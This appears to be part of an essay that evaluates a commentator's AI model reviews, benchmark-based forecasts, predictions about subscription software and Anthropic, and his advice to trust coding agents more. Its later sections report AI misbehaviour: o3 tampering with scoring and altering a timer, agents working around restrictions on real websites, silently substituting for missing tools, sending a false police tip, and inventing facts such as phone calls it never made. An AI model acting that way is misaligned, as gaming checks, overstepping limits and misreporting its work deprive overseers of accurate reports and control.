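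OpenAI's expert reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's, but Bindu Reddy, who runs the software company Abacus.AI, reported that o3-pro scored no higher than o3 overall on LiveBench, a collection of standard tests, and was far behind on the part that tests coding with agents. These results support Wrigley's warning about everyday coding. There is less evidence for his advice to use o3-pro for the hardest problems. The economist Tyler Cowen said that it solved economics problems that o3 could not, but another user had yet to see a noticeably better answer.

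Wrigley also saw the long thinking times as good in themselves, because he wanted a model allowed to think for a long time, while Every counted the same waits as a fault. A longer wait is worthwhile only if it produces a better answer, and Wrigley's post reports the thinking times but doesn't include the answers.

His August 2025 review of GPT-5 was more critical. He called the model excellent for chat but overhyped, and said Claude Code with Opus was still better for programming. Latent Space's early-access reviewer was much more favorable.

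Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had overhyped the release. His reviews, both titled *GPT-5s Are Alive*, explain why "excellent for chat" is hard to check. ChatGPT's new default was a router, software that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer, and it was broken for part of the first day. Mowshowitz thought the reasoning version was a substantial improvement but the fast one was not much better than GPT-4o, so two people who said they had tried GPT-5 might have used quite different models.

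Users disagreed about whether Claude or GPT-5 was better for programming. The developer Sully called Opus with Claude Code "still unbeatable", but found GPT-5 slightly better than Claude Sonnet inside Cursor. Nabeel Qureshi thought GPT-5 in Cursor was about as good as Claude Code with Sonnet, and better at complicated interfaces. Another user ran Claude and GPT-5 side by side for a couple of days and moved almost entirely to GPT-5, which built small apps faster and closer to what he had asked for.

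OpenAI's claims conflicted with Wrigley's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new high score on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs, and an OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-5 was "way better" than Opus 4.1 at software engineering and less than a fifth of the price. Mowshowitz rejected the claim about quality. In the second review, he judged both models plausible choices for coding, though he had not written any code since before Opus 4 came out and had never tried Claude Code.

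Wrigley's preference was therefore reasonable, and many experienced users shared it, but he was judging a model and its harness together. Ben Hylak, a developer who called GPT-5 "a fantastic model with the right harness", complained that companies had just swapped it into products built around Sonnet. Wrigley's verdict didn't account for price, but it was useful to someone choosing a coding tool that month. It was weaker evidence that Opus itself was better at programming.

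The o3-pro and GPT-5 posts show that Wrigley doesn't praise everything. His adjectives are still a poor guide, because he used very strong ones for both o1 pro and o3-pro. How he used each model is more informative. He replaced a step in his daily work with o1 pro, used o3-pro for emergencies, and did not replace Claude Code with GPT-5.

None of the readable posts reviews Claude 4 or any model released in 2026, so the only sign of how Wrigley rated the Claude 4 models is his preference for Opus in the GPT-5 review.

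The comparison behind that preference was also soon out of date. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for its coding agent, Codex, which made Codex a stronger competitor than it had been in August. Even so, half of the respondents to METR's survey of February to April 2026 used Claude Code regularly. They were not a representative sample, and by then Claude Code ran newer models than the one Wrigley had preferred.

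## Forecasts about AI and the economy, and advice to trust agents more

Wrigley made his boldest forecast on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. He wrote of "the early days of the singularity" and said that nobody without o3 could outcompete someone who had it. The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI improves so fast, partly by improving itself, that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

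The post was a reaction to the announced scores because, as Willison noted during the announcement, OpenAI was offering early access only to researchers who would help test the model's safety. Some of the scores were ordinary improvements, such as o3's 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions, up from o1's 78%, but two others looked like a sharp departure from earlier models.

One was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's best models took four years to go from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The other was on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced that o3 scored over 25% and said that every other available model scored below 2%.

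François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, shared Wrigley's excitement and called the result a "genuine breakthrough". But he did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. It was also more expensive than people, whom ARC Prize had paid roughly $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize estimates that o3 cost $26 per puzzle on the cheaper setting and $4,560 on the other.

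### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 four months later, and independent testers got much lower scores.

| Test | Announced, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% (low effort) and 53% (medium effort) |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | Not yet released | Under 3% |
| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |

The ARC scores differ mainly because they came from different models. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the public o3 for chat and other products, and that users would get less computation than the December version had. At high effort, the public model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the earliest answers tended to be for easier puzzles.

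The FrontierMath gap has a similar explanation. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, saying at the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI’s o3* that the test had also changed. Both versions were flawed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so neither score for o3 is exact. OpenAI had also paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

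The December scores were therefore real, but the public never received the system that produced them. Wrigley had no way of knowing this when he wrote that nobody could compete without o3, but he could have waited to use it first.

The claim about competition was wrong even for OpenAI's own products. The smaller o4-mini, released the same day as o3, scored between 15% and 19% on Epoch's April test, so a mathematician without o3 could have had the better tool. An advantage that anyone can buy also doesn't last long. And a model's score is a poor guide to who wins in business. In METR's first trial, run that spring, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

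Users soon found that o3 also made things up. Mowshowitz described the problem in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, though he wrote that he loved the model and used it for most of his queries. One person asked where to get oatmeal and was told that o3 had confirmed the details in several phone calls made within eight seconds. Another spent about 90 minutes on a task that turned out to be impossible, following o3's directions to menus and functions that did not exist. The forecaster Peter Wildeford caught it inventing facts three times in about ten hours, once in an email he was about to send.

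OpenAI's own tests support these complaints. On questions about people, o3 gave false information 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with o1's 47%, because it made more claims overall. An expert who can spot the false claims might still benefit from o3. Someone using it to compete in an unfamiliar field, where Wrigley's claim implied the largest gains, would have more trouble.

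The economist Tyler Cowen considered o3 to be AGI. Wildeford disagreed in *Weekend Links #12* because o3 still lost at tic-tac-toe and couldn't reliably count fingers.

### Whether progress accelerated

The broader forecast has held up much better than the claim about o3. "The early days of the singularity" sets no threshold, so nobody can show whether December 2024 qualified. But the phrase implies that AI would soon improve much faster than before, which people can check.

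Mathematics is the clearest case. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 87% of the main FrontierMath set in 2026, compared with about 10% for the released o3. It scored 88% on the hardest group of problems, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Corrections to the problems could explain some of the rise, but fewer than half were corrected, so they can't account for most of it. AI had also begun to solve open problems, including a longstanding one posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

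The results on puzzles are similar. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In one configuration, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency.

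Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. It scored 62.7% at best with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes how OpenAI's figure rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99% on the published page, but ARC Prize measured both 98.6% and 99.9% itself, at different levels of reasoning effort.

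A rapid rise on one test can exaggerate acceleration, because a steadily improving model may go from failing nearly all problems of similar difficulty to solving nearly all of them within a few months. METR's time horizons avoid some of this because they have no ceiling at 100%. According to OpenAI's report on o3, METR found that the model exceeded projections based on earlier trends. That is better evidence of acceleration than any single score, and it concerns the model Wrigley was writing about.

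Wrigley was therefore right that something important had changed by the end of 2024. Whether it was the start of a singularity also depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 measures that. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it is still working out how a future test could measure self-improvement.

### Replacing subscription software

In January 2025 Wrigley claimed that the software-as-a-service (SaaS) model was breaking. Most business software is sold through this kind of subscription, often for a monthly fee per user. As evidence, Wrigley cited seven products replaced with AI-built ones in about six hours, saving $7,500 a year.

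The $7,500 saving, a little over $1,000 per product, is plausible, but it leaves out maintenance. A subscription covers bug fixes, backups and security updates as well as the program. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its first trial, $7,500 is worth 50 hours of work, and building the replacements took six. If maintaining all seven takes more than the remaining 44 hours in the first year, or about 50 minutes a week, the replacements cost more than the subscriptions.

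Two anecdotes followed in February, one about an advertising campaign that brought in about $600 a day and the other about a beginner whose invoice app earned $3,000 a month. Without the cost of the advertisements, the $600 doesn't show whether the campaign made money. The invoice app is better evidence that a beginner can now build something people pay for. It is odd evidence against subscriptions, though, because if customers pay for it monthly, the beginner is also selling a subscription.

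One case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, and a teacher with a large audience hears about far more successes than failures. If 1,000 students each tried to sell an app and only 1% succeeded, there would still be ten good stories to post. Finding out whether the whole business model was breaking requires looking at the companies that depend on it.

Investors came to share Wrigley's view for a while. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that an index of large American software companies fell more than 26% between late January and April 2026. Investors feared that businesses would use tools such as Claude Code to build their own software, and that companies with fewer employees would pay for fewer users. The sell-off became known as the "SaaSpocalypse".

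The shares then recovered, and by 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025. By then, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 20.6% in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8% at the end of March. Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic, reports that software shares were slightly down for the year in late November, after a fall in technology shares that hit chipmakers hardest. A strategist at State Street, an investment company, told the newspaper that many of the largest software companies still had strong profits and dependable sales.

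Individual companies differed widely from the average. By late November the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had risen 72% and 89% since January, while Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30% and Intuit had lost 58%. Intuit makes QuickBooks, which small businesses use for accounts and invoices, so a beginner's invoice app might threaten a company like it. But share prices reflect what investors expect as well as what customers have done. Salesforce's shares were down for the year even though it had reported strong earnings.

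The subscription model was not breaking in January 2025 and had not broken by the end of 2026. But Wrigley identified a risk about a year before it frightened investors, and that risk remains. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to established software companies.

### The forecast about Anthropic

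In his December 2025 review of Opus 4.5, Wrigley forecast that Anthropic's 2026 revenue would beat expectations and that the company might pass OpenAI in valuation by early 2027. These forecasts are more precise than the singularity post.

The revenue forecast is still hard to score because Wrigley didn't say whose expectations he meant. Anthropic's investors, managers and outside analysts may all have had different figures. "Revenue" can also mean either the money earned over the whole of 2026 or a "run rate", which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company is growing quickly, its run rate in December can be far above its actual revenue for the year. Wrigley used the word "might" in his valuation forecast, so no outcome could prove it wrong. If he had given a probability, such as 30%, readers could at least have compared it with other people's estimates.

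Events in 2026 fit his optimism about Anthropic's business. Herbert reports that the sell-off in software shares sped up after Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work, so investors saw the company as a serious competitor. In September The American Bazaar, which published Sunil's article, reported that Nvidia was considering investing $10 billion in Anthropic's IPO. Neither the sell-off nor the possible investment is a measure of Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic goes public and OpenAI stays private, the comparison between them will be harder, because traders will reprice Anthropic every day while OpenAI's valuation will date from its last sale of shares.

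### Trusting agents more

The same review advised people to trust the model more and watch it less. There is a good case for this, because users who learned to work with weaker models may keep checking every step out of habit, and a person who has to approve each command can't run several agents at once. Klaassen of Every, who ran 11 projects in six hours, probably couldn't have done so while approving each command.

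Watching also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if mistakes are common or serious enough. If an agent fails one task in ten and each failure takes half an hour to fix, leaving it alone loses an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes per task, so spending ten minutes watching each task wastes time. If the agent fails only one task in 100 but each failure destroys records that take 40 hours to rebuild, the average loss is 0.01 × 2,400 = 24 minutes, and watching is worthwhile even though the agent is ten times as reliable.

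Wrigley's advice therefore depends on how much damage a mistake can do as well as on how good the model is. Anthropic, for example, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

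In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the model's maker took that long, a small business that follows the advice to watch agents less might never find out about a similar mistake.

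These incidents don't show how often Opus 4.5 misbehaved, and Wrigley had already warned that computer use was not ready for production. But his advice relies on agents making their failures visible, and Every had found that Opus 4.5 sometimes invented a substitute for a missing tool without saying so.

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 test scenarios. The last column below is calculated from its rates, assuming that each run is independent.

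| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these rates are better for comparing models than for predicting behavior in an office. They are still a reason not to apply advice about one model to agents in general.

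Averages can also hide the tasks on which cheating is common. When METR tested o3 before its release, the model tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. But on one task, where it had to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some of these it altered the timer, so a user who looked only at the reported speed would have thought slow code was fast.

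Wrigley's advice suits work that is easy to undo and check, such as a prototype, a private tool with no customer data, or a change to a copy of a program that has good tests. For such work, the user can ignore the steps and examine the result, ideally with tests that the agent can't edit. The advice doesn't suit payments, live customer records, security settings or external messages, where mistakes may cause harm before anyone checks. An agent can still prepare this work, but a person should approve it before it takes effect.
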